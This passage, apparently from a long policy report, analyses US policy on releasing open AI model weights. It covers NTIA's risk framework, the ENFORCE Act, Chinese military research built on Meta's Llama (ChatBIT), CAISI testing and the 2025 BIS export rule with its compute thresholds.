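If the government in the example requires a licence to buy the materials, the case moves to the bottom row, where the entry for a master's degree is "nothing", and developers can keep publishing open weights. If a better model then allows a hobbyist to make the same weapon, the case moves one column to the left. Because the government already regulates the materials heavily, its only remaining response is to restrict models.

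The grid leaves out much of the reasoning in the rest of the report. It has no place for benefits, although NTIA said officials should sometimes count them. It also treats open and closed models together, since the response "models" covers both. An official using it would still have to work out whether open weights add any danger that a closed model does not, which the marginal-risk test was supposed to determine.

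The grid is no use for assessing a foreign army. NTIA explicitly separated this risk from that of scientifically sophisticated actors who create more powerful weapons. Under the grid, a model is less worrying if only someone with a doctorate could misuse it, because few such people would want to and the government can regulate their suppliers. This reasoning doesn't apply to an army, which employs plenty of people with doctorates and has its own suppliers. The doctorate column doesn't include restricting models as a response, so applying the grid to the PLA would never lead an official to restrict them.

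### What a grid for military access might look like

The following sketch is an illustration and not NTIA's. It keeps the structure of the template but changes the indicators.

One indicator could be how much better a new American model would do the army's work than the best model the army can already get. An intelligence agency could estimate this before release by fine-tuning the new model and its Chinese rivals on similar material, such as the agency's intercepted messages, and comparing the results. The other indicator could be how much progress the army has made with earlier open models.

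| Gain over the best model the army can get | No known use of earlier models | Research papers only | Units buying or using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Publish | Publish | Publish and watch the units |
| Moderate | Publish | Publish and watch the researchers | Tighten controls on the chips needed to run it |
| Large, and rivals are over a year behind | Delay while agencies test further | Give weights only to vetted users | Withhold weights and offer allies hosted access |

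Suppose the army's current model for sorting intercepted messages misfiles ten in a hundred, a new American model would misfile eight, and a Chinese model due next month would misfile nine. The gain is small, so the American model's developer may publish it even if army units already use such models. If the American model misfiled only one in a hundred and no other developer was close, the case would fall in the bottom row.

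The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be as much a political decision as a technical one. Officials would have to weigh the army's gain against the loss to a ministry in Seoul that could not get the weights. The results would probably be secret, so a company told to withhold a model could not check the reasons. But officials would at least have to say how large a military gain would justify a restriction, which NTIA never did. The exercise also suggests that restriction makes little sense once Chinese developers publish models of similar quality, because nearly every American release would then fall in the top row.

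### Evidence that arrives too late

The main objection to the scheme is that the evidence may come too late. NTIA conceded this, explaining that researchers mostly test models that developers have already released. Acting too late is also harder to correct than restricting a model unnecessarily, because a government can lift a restriction but cannot undo a release.

NTIA qualified this concession by saying that the problem might persist without changes in research and monitoring. Testing closed models was meant to be that change. This would solve the problem only if open models take longer to match closed ones than the government takes to react, which looks doubtful on the figures for 2026.

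Testing the open model itself before publication is a better answer, because testers can catch abilities that no closed model has shown. Anthony Barrett, in a comment that NTIA quotes, proposed that developers first offer a model under controlled access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without serious problems. The Chinese company Z.ai did something similar in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That is better than nothing, but two weeks is short. Research quoted by NTIA found that studying a model's effects on society takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

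Governments can also act after a model is released, by restricting materials or protecting likely targets. These measures are reasonable against a home-made weapon but less helpful against an army. The obvious equivalent for an army is to control the chips that run the model.

A restriction is also not quite as easy to reverse as claimed. If developers in Manila switch to Chinese models while American ones are unavailable, they may not switch back. This is probably the best reply to the objection, though it relies on NTIA's largely unproven claims about what keeps foreign users loyal.

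Late evidence is a bigger problem for some risks than for others. A single release might be enough for someone planning a biological attack. An army needs months or years to build a model into its systems and train people to use it, and it would usually want the next model too. A restriction that came one generation late could therefore still deny it later models. But armies hide what they do, so the evidence might come several generations late.

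### What became of the scheme

NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and the president who received them left office less than six months later. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, he told his advisers to identify actions taken under the order that might obstruct his own policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

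The compulsory part of the evidence-gathering lapsed. Biden had told the Commerce Department to make developers report their plans for training advanced models and the results of their safety tests. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the department was to do so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. NTIA had cited this reporting as a step towards the evidence it wanted.

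In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports routine. It said one aim was to limit misuse by foreign adversaries. The rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter if their training runs or computing clusters passed certain thresholds. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI law, lists only the proposal.

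The government kept its AI testing body but renamed it twice. In January 2025, the AI Safety Institute had about 30 employees and an uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By late 2026 it had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and comparing American models with those of adversaries.

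CAISI does some of what NTIA asked for. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading American companies agreed in May 2026 to let the government test their models before release. CAISI also tracks the progress of the best American and Chinese models, which comes close to measuring the runway because the strongest American models are closed and many of the leading Chinese ones are open. NTIA worried about China using American models, but much of the concern is now about Chinese models that others might adopt. The duties NIST lists for CAISI include looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in those models, but NIST does not mention what foreign armies do with American weights.

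The government has only part of the capacity NTIA hoped for. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to do more, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that far too little for its duties. NIST has also had to look for companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI to test, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. CAISI has no basis in statute, so a future administration could close it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI into law.

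NTIA wanted the results of pre-release tests made public as far as possible. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish, arguing that its work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, so the pause was either partial or brief.

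The closest equivalent to NTIA's thresholds is in Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

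NTIA wanted thresholds for many risks, each with a set of responses that might include restriction. Trump's order sets up a single threshold, for cyber capabilities, and a model that crosses it qualifies for voluntary review. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot easily tell how close any open-weight model has come to the threshold. The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement for publishing models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. In July an unnamed White House official did not rule out further executive action over open models and China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

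## Chinese military research on Llama and the reaction in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act) on May 8, 2024, while NTIA was still reviewing its comments. The bill, which the committee took up that spring, addressed the legal power the government would need if it decided to restrict weights. Its original sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the China select committee.

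McCaul presented the bill that spring as a control on closed models. In November, after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built on Meta's Llama, he offered the same bill as the solution, even though Llama is an open model.

### The power McCaul wanted

The sponsors wanted to close a gap in export-control law. BIS could stop an American company from selling China the chips needed to train a powerful model, but it had no clear authority over the model itself, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the bill. A company could therefore sell its best model to a Chinese buyer without applying for a licence. In a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Krishnamoorthi warned that the Chinese military could acquire AI systems that would help it mount cyberattacks on the United States.

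The *ENFORCE Act* (AGORA, 2024) explicitly included model weights in its definition of an AI system. At first the new power would cover any system that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. Within a year the Commerce Department would have to write its own definition, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The bill's examples of dangerous tasks came almost unchanged from Biden's executive order: weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and the deception of human overseers. But McCaul left out the order's minimum size of tens of billions of weights, and added models similar to ones that had unexpectedly developed dangerous abilities.

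The government could have required a licence to export such a system. It could also have controlled what Americans do for foreign AI developers, for example by making companies do security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. BIS would not have had to use any of these powers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Countering China in the 118th Congress* (2024) describes the bill as a control on "military-grade" model weights. The bill as introduced doesn't use that term or a similar one. It would have covered a model that helped amateurs make a poison, even if no military wanted the model, but might not have covered one that was excellent at sorting intercepted messages. The introduced text also didn't call for a report from the Pentagon or anyone else on how the PLA was using American weights, although the committee amended the bill before voting on it.

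### An assurance about open models

The committee approved the bill on May 22 by 43 votes to 3. Before the vote, McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and said BIS could design controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). Eight Republicans and four Democrats eventually sponsored the bill (LegiScan, *ENFORCE Act*, 2024).

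The introduced text contained no such exception. It defined covered systems by what they can do, regardless of how the developer distributes them. It also let the president require licences for items "not subject to control" under the existing export-control law, which might have let a later administration bypass the exclusion for published weights. McCaul may have had no interest in open models, but the assurance would not have bound the officials who used the power.

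The ACLU (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Open Technology Institute had raised the problem in a letter to the committee the day before the vote. They argued that the bill would let the Commerce Department effectively ban the publication of AI systems online. Anything on a public website is available abroad, so posting it could count as exporting it. The groups doubted that the exclusion for published software would help, because it applies only if the publisher puts no restrictions on further dissemination, and many "open" models come with conditions.

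Meta's licence for Llama prohibits military use and requires services with more than 700 million users to ask the company for permission. A government lawyer could argue that these conditions mean the model isn't really "published" and is therefore subject to export control. Meta could reply that the regulation refers to restrictions on redistributing software, and that a ban on military use doesn't restrict redistribution. The groups wanted Congress to settle the matter by instructing BIS, in the bill or in a committee report, to make sure the exclusion for published software covered open AI systems.

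The groups also expected the bill to face First Amendment problems in court. In *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court had held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Since the bill covered a whole AI system, including its code, a challenger would have had a stronger case against it than against a rule on weights alone. The government would then have needed evidence of the harm, and the groups knew of nothing beyond speculation to show that AI appreciably increased the risks the bill listed.

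### What Reuters and Jamestown found

Limited evidence appeared on November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters story, reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a longer study of Chinese research on Llama. The two draw on some of the same papers, and the Reuters story quotes Cheung as an expert, so they are not independent discoveries.

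*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an article in a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology, introduced ChatBIT. Open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software, is information about foreign militaries that analysts gather from public material such as news reports and websites. The researchers wanted a language model to help with this work but found that existing ones made up too many facts.

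Two of the six authors work at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. The other four are at civilian universities, three of them at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The grant came from Beijing's municipal science foundation. The project looks more like university research with military partners than a weapons programme.

The team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Cheung cites their article as an example of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that requires less computing power. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids. In the 13-billion-weight Llama, a typical grid has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA keeps those numbers fixed during training, trains two thin grids, perhaps 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120,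 and adds their product to the original. At those sizes, the user trains only about 82,000 numbers per grid, roughly 0.3 percent of the number in the original. A small university team can therefore adapt a model that it might never have had the money or skill to build.

### Which Llama?

Accounts conflict on which Llama model the researchers built on. One newspaper's version of Pomfret and Pang's story names "Llama 2 13B" and dates its release to February 2023. Dawn's version, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), also names Llama 2 but omits the date, and Profit's version names only "Llama 13B". Cheung calls the model Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and a training set of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

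ChatBIT was almost certainly built on Llama 1. Zhang and colleagues call the base model "LLaMA-13B", a capitalization Meta used only for the first generation. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens and didn't release it until July 2023, so the date also fits Llama 1.

Meta gave the Llama 1 weights only to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use, but within about a week somebody had leaked them through BitTorrent. The Chinese team might have applied through a university or used the leaked copy. Either way, ChatBIT is weak evidence about the effects of fully open publication. It is better evidence against one of the compromises NTIA considered, giving weights only to selected users, because that works only if none of them shares the files.

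### A small improvement over Vicuna

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of Llama 1, made by American academics. They asked both models military questions and scored the answers by how closely the wording matched reference answers.

| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
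| ROUGE-1 | Single words in common | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words in common | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order, allowing gaps | 1.59 |

Researchers usually report these scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so the leads are small. The scores also don't measure accuracy. If the reference answer is "The laboratory's headquarters are in Maryland", a model that answers "The laboratory's headquarters are in Virginia" matches five of the six words and scores about 83 on a simple version of ROUGE-1. A correct answer such as "It is based in Maryland" matches only two words and scores about 33. ChatBIT was trained on military dialogues, so it might have learned the style of the reference answers without learning many more facts.

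The ChatBIT team concluded that its model gives more accurate and reliable information, and Cheung repeats two of the team's examples. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of how much a weapon contributes to combat power. The team picked these examples itself, and an intelligence officer would want to know how often ChatBIT invents facts, the problem the team set out to solve.

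Much of the press coverage credited ChatBIT with a far more impressive result. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* said in its headline that ChatBIT allegedly performs at around 90 percent of GPT-4's level. That figure refers to Vicuna, a different model. Pomfret and Pang had written that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, and Cheung's study shows that the model was Vicuna-13B. Even for Vicuna, the figure overstates what its developers had claimed. In March 2023 they said it had reached 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, which was then weaker than GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge.

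Vicuna's 90 percent score doesn't set a minimum for ChatBIT's quality, because the two models were tested differently. Vicuna's developers used general questions and an AI judge, whereas the ChatBIT team used military questions and counted matching words. A model can easily improve on the second test while getting worse on the first.

### Jamming, war games and policing

The article on jamming is arguably of more military interest than ChatBIT. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker that supplies the PLA, used Llama 2 to help simulated aircraft jam enemy radar. They combined it with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to get a higher score. Llama 2 set the broad parameters of the jamming, and the agent made quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. According to Cheung, the combination raised the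 score by about 25 to 31 percent in one simulation.

NTIA had listed jamming as a possible use three months earlier without explaining what an AI model of this kind would contribute. AVIC proposed that a language model could handle the planning and leave the fast decisions to specialised software. The researchers' own simulation determines the score, and a 31 percent rise doesn't mean that 31 percent more aircraft would survive. Cheung mentions no comparison with a Chinese model in the same role, so the result doesn't show that AVIC needed Llama.

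Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 in war games to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers train with or against. The model would choose a strategy and then vary each unit's behaviour to make opponents less predictable. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest Llama model available when Meta released Llama 2. Cheung thinks this could improve PLA training but gives no measured results.

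Chinese police researchers also proposed using Llama to summarise reports, classify incidents and search social media posts and crime records. Cheung describes the models as "deployed" in the heading of the section on this work and the jamming, but writes in the text only that experts are studying these uses, including in the city of Yueqing. Cheung also writes that researchers have built training material from classified documents. This would be important if the PLA were doing it, but the source in the notes is an article about policing.

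None of the papers shows that a military unit used a Llama-based model in its work. Pomfret and Pang noted that the ChatBIT researchers did not say whether the model had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers listed planning, training simulations and command decisions only as uses to explore in future.

An army has good reason to hide what it has deployed, so the absence of published evidence proves little, but such secrecy is not evidence that the PLA has deployed a Llama-based model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours limits on releasing future models, wrote that the PLA had one "deployed" at least five months before Meta allowed American forces to use Llama. The five months run from the publication of an academic article.

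### How Congress and Meta responded

Moolenaar also claimed more than the evidence supported. The House Select Committee on the CCP's November 8 press release, *Moolenaar* (2024), describes ChatBIT as supporting the PLA with "real-time intelligence and military decision-making". Moolenaar said that China was using American technology to tip the global balance of power and called for "a critical reassessment" of how the United States protects its lead. The statement didn't propose a ban on publishing weights or any other specific measure.

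McCaul argued that a specific measure, the ENFORCE Act, was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), an article on the website Just Security. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance in May that the bill left open-source models alone. The bill could have kept Llama from the PLA only if it applied to open-source models, in which case the civil-liberties groups had been right about it.

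The bill probably wouldn't have covered this model anyway. Even if it had been law in February 2023, officials would have struggled to show that a Llama model with 13 billion weights performed well at designing weapons of mass destruction or breaking into computer networks. They could have relied on the bill's general wording about serious risks to national security, but only by treating the ability to answer questions about foreign armies as such a risk, and that standard would have covered nearly every language model.

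The Pentagon reacted more calmly. Its spokesman, John Supple, told Reuters that open-source models had both benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring what competitors could do. NTIA had recommended similar monitoring in July.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use by the PLA was "unauthorized" and against the company's acceptable-use policy. In Dawn's version of the story, a Meta spokesperson added that "a single, and outdated, version of an American open-source model" was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Joelle Pineau, who helped run AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in a typical training set.

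Pineau's comparison is a little misleading, because fine-tuning sets are normally tiny compared with the original training data, and Meta had already paid to train Llama on a trillion tokens. Pineau made a better point in asking what new abilities the researchers had achieved, since 100,000 dialogues can teach a model some vocabulary and a style of answering but are unlikely to make it much better at reasoning.

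On November 4, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, as an exception to its ban on military use. The timing may have been a coincidence, but Meta was in effect acknowledging that the ban had restricted law-abiding American contractors and not AVIC, which could ignore the terms without consequences. The exception did not make the ban any easier to enforce against AVIC.

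Congress returned to the issue in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. She said the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and claimed there was "a straight line" from those briefings to China's military AI models, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025). TechSpot reported that the briefings had begun by 2015. Meta said her claims were false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025).

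Wynn-Williams left the company in 2017, more than five years before it released the first Llama, so she could not have seen any connection between Llama and what Facebook told officials in 2015. ChatBIT can also be explained without one. Its team had to obtain some files and know how to fine-tune them, and Facebook's statements in 2015 would have made little difference to either. The testimony did turn the senators' attention to whether Meta had been honest about China. The next day, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the company's alleged willingness to jeopardise American interests and lie to Congress (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). His complaint was about Meta's conduct, which a law on model weights would not have addressed.

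### Did Llama give the PLA a real capability?

Licence terms don't keep a model away from a foreign army. Meta prohibited military use, but the researchers used Llama anyway and published their work under their own names. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". Stricter wording would make no difference, because Meta can hardly expect a Chinese court to enforce the terms against a PLA institute and has no account it could close to cut off access.

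It's much less clear that the PLA gained anything important. Meta reported that training the 13-billion-weight Llama took about 135,000 processor hours. At two dollars an hour, a plausible rental price for the chips, that comes to about $270,000. Meta's engineers and failed experiments cost much more, but Meta described its method in a public paper. The saving would matter less to the armed forces of a country already training its own large models than to a university department.

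Alternatives also arrived quickly. By September 2023 the Chinese companies Baichuan and Alibaba had both released open models of about the same size, with better Chinese than Llama's. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers considered Llama's lack of Chinese text a weakness for military work. The ChatBIT team compared their model only with Vicuna, which dates from March 2023, and this suggests that they did much of the work before these alternatives existed. Llama may have let them start a few months earlier, but by the time their article appeared, Llama 1 probably offered almost no benefit over the alternatives.

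Cheung's best argument is that ChatBIT was one of several projects. AVIC, NORINCO and police researchers all chose Llama, and two of them used a newer generation than ChatBIT's. Cheung calls Llama "a preferred model" for military and security applications in China. But he looked for uses of Llama and didn't count comparable projects that used Chinese models, so his study can't establish a preference. A count of base models across a few hundred PLA papers would have been more informative than a detailed account of four. It would also have shown whether Chinese researchers were relying more or less on American releases over time.

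The Just Security article opposed restrictions on open weights and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted limits on future releases, but both treated the Llama model in the story as too old or too weak to worry about. The article pointed out that some Chinese models already matched or surpassed American ones, and argued that limiting American open models would give China much of the world market. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 rivalled a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on most tests. It worried about future releases because it expected chip controls to widen the American lead, after which a single release by Meta could let China catch up "overnight".

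This is a much stronger argument for restriction than ChatBIT, because it covers the situation where publishing weights would give an adversary something it could not produce. But it depended on a forecast that has not held up for open models, since the strongest one in mid-2026 was probably Chinese. The argument would still apply if a developer decided to publish one of the best American closed models.

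The Foundation for American Innovation also inferred from Meta's lobbying against the ENFORCE Act that the company meant to publish models with dangerous capabilities. That doesn't follow, because a company with only harmless plans could also object to a bill that defined its target so loosely and left the final definition to officials.

Some observers thought no American policy could have prevented this sort of use. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he couldn't see how to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because leading Chinese and American scientists collaborate so much. That collaboration would continue whatever Meta did with its weights. Hannas was surely right that the United States cannot exclude China from AI research altogether, but it could still delay China's access to a particular model, which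 can be useful in military competition.

### Why no restriction became law

The ENFORCE Act never reached a vote of the full House, and its last recorded step was the committee vote in May 2024. In June, supporters proposed a bipartisan amendment to the annual defence bill, which attracts proposals that would struggle alone because Congress passes it every year. Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024) reported that the amendment would have clarified BIS's authority to restrict exports of AI software to foreign adversaries. The final defence act did not include it. The ENFORCE Act expired with that Congress in January 2025, about two months after the Reuters story.

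This was partly because the news arrived just before an election, and a new president would be able to choose a new export policy within weeks. Opposition from Meta and the civil-liberties groups may have helped stall the bill earlier in the year, though no public evidence shows that it was decisive. The change of committee chairman probably wasn't decisive, since McCaul's successor, Brian Mast, had cosponsored the bill.

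The chairman had told members that the bill would leave open-source models alone, so the 43 votes for it in committee were not votes to restrict open weights. To use the bill to prevent another ChatBIT, members would have had to support such restrictions over the objections of companies and researchers who build on open models, with a 13-billion-parameter chatbot as the main evidence.

In December 2024, however, the House's bipartisan task force on AI, with twelve members from each party, found only limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended that Congress keep monitoring the risks. The task force reported after the news about ChatBIT, so it could have cited Chinese military use as a reason for restrictions, but it favored waiting for better evidence, as NTIA had.

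Meanwhile the bill's original purpose was becoming less urgent. In January 2025 BIS imposed its first control on the weights of some advanced closed models under its existing powers, which weakened the claim that it needed a new law to act. McCaul was still recommending the ENFORCE Act in early 2025, and Kharon quotes him telling a House hearing that nothing could justify an American company "selling to China military-grade AI technology". Nobody had sold Llama to the PLA, though, and a rule against sales wouldn't have stopped the PLA from downloading it. By then many members were more worried about Americans using DeepSeek's models than about the Chinese military using Meta's. Some later wanted the government to promote American open models, and in September 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill to do so, according to Rep. Gabe Evans's office (2026).

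## The January 2025 export rule and the arrival of DeepSeek

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. BIS used its existing powers, although the sponsors of the ENFORCE Act had thought such a control required a new law. A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model, o1, on several mathematics and programming tests. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before any company had to comply with it. R1 had a more lasting effect because it led people to question what the United States would gain by withholding American weights while China was publishing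 its own.

### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security was mainly worried that China would get chips and weights through other countries, since Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It therefore required a licence to export leading AI chips to any country, then added exceptions. Companies from eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and France, could buy chips with few formalities. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained under the existing strict rules. All other countries faced limits on quantity. These included Poland and the Philippines, which NTIA had named six months earlier as supporters of open models.

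For weights, BIS added an entry called 4E091 to its control list. It covered closed models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. BIS explained how to count them. For each piece of training data, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. This gives a simple formula:

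operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the largest known training run of any open model at the time. It has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

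BIS considered the number of operations used in training a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, though it was open to better measures. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights from smaller training runs were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier.

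BIS controlled the weights because the rest of a model is hard to keep secret. A foreign military might copy a model's design and code, but could do little with them unless it had the weights or the thousands of chips needed to train its own. Since a single leak would give it the weights, BIS would normally refuse a licence to export them, except to recipients in the partner countries. A bank in Poland, which was not a partner country, would probably not have got a licence to run an American laboratory's best weights on its own servers. It could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on hosted access.

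The control also applied to large closed models that foreign developers trained on chips covered by US export rules. In theory, a Chinese company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights abroad, but not to publish them.

### Why BIS exempted published weights

Export-control law already excluded published technology and software, and BIS described the exemption for open weights as consistent with its "general practice". But BIS also presented the exemption as a policy choice, saying it had determined that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks.

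BIS cited NTIA's report in support, although NTIA had found too little evidence to say whether the risks or the benefits were greater. BIS offered no new evidence to settle the question. As examples of who benefits, BIS named small research groups that study safety or defend against cyberattacks, small companies that build translation software, and outside experts who test models for dangers. It did not repeat NTIA's argument that open American models would strengthen ties with allies.

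BIS also left foreign militaries out of this part of its reasoning, although elsewhere in the rule it recalled its 2022 finding that they would use advanced AI for planning, logistics, signals intelligence and jamming. By January 2025 the research on ChatBIT and AVIC's jamming simulation was public. BIS could reasonably have replied that the Llama models involved were far below its threshold and that China had similar ones anyway, but it never did.

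BIS's best argument for the exemption was that no known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that government agencies judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Open models were weaker partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. The exemption therefore gave up very little control in January 2025. But this argument would no longer hold if an American company published a model as good as the best closed ones, and BIS made no provision for that beyond repeating NTIA's promise to monitor the risks. It did not ask developers to give notice before publishing a very large model or to let the government test it.

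### When an open model catches up

BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that these models were free of controls even if their training took more than 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff noted that the exemption allowed the threshold for control to "float upwards" as open models improved.

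In the preamble, which explains the rule before the legal text begins, BIS described the exemption in terms of what models can do, but the regulation itself compares the number of operations used to train them. An exporter has to work out how many operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open one. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that are exempt.

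Suppose an American company wants to send the Polish bank the weights of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The best open model is weaker, and anyone could match it with 4 × 10^25 operations. The company needs a licence and will probably not get one. Then another developer publishes an open model that performs slightly better than the closed one. The outcome now depends on how much compute it takes to train a model that good.

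| Situation | Operations needed to match the best open model | Status of the closed model under the preamble | Status under the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new open model | 4 × 10^25 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| After, if matching it is expensive | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |
| After, if matching it is cheap | 5 × 10^25 | Exempt | Licence needed |

In the last row, the Polish bank can download a better model for free, but the company still needs permission to send it the weaker one. BIS probably didn't intend this. It could have fixed the problem in guidance, which companies were allowed to rely on when classifying their models, but the rule did not last long enough for that.

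R1 was close to the last row. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses only about 37 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The extra training for R1 added comparatively little. Because the threshold was expressed in operations, R1 could hardly have raised it, however good the model was.

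*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes the exemption as a ratchet that frees more closed models as open ones improve. That description fits the rule's preamble, but under the regulation itself the exemption expands only when the better open models are also expensive to match.

BIS also let companies fine-tune published weights and keep the result closed without coming under the control, provided the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit is 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation, or in both cases a quarter of the figure for matching the best open model if that is higher. Both numbers are far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires, and a project the size of ChatBIT would use less than a millionth of either.

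### Guarding weights that anyone may publish

The rule looks inconsistent. BIS would probably have stopped an American company from sending its weights to the Polish bank, because the bank might let them leak to China. Yet the company could have posted the same weights on Hugging Face, where the PLA could download them directly. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls this a deliberate choice made with "full knowledge of the security implications".

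The best defence is that publishing a model has benefits that theft does not, even when both do the same military harm. Only China gains if it steals a closed model, whereas a published model is also available to American universities, start-ups and allied governments. BIS drew roughly this contrast when it noted that only the developer, those who negotiate access and thieves can use closed weights. A government can therefore consistently want private weights to be well protected and still let their owners publish them.

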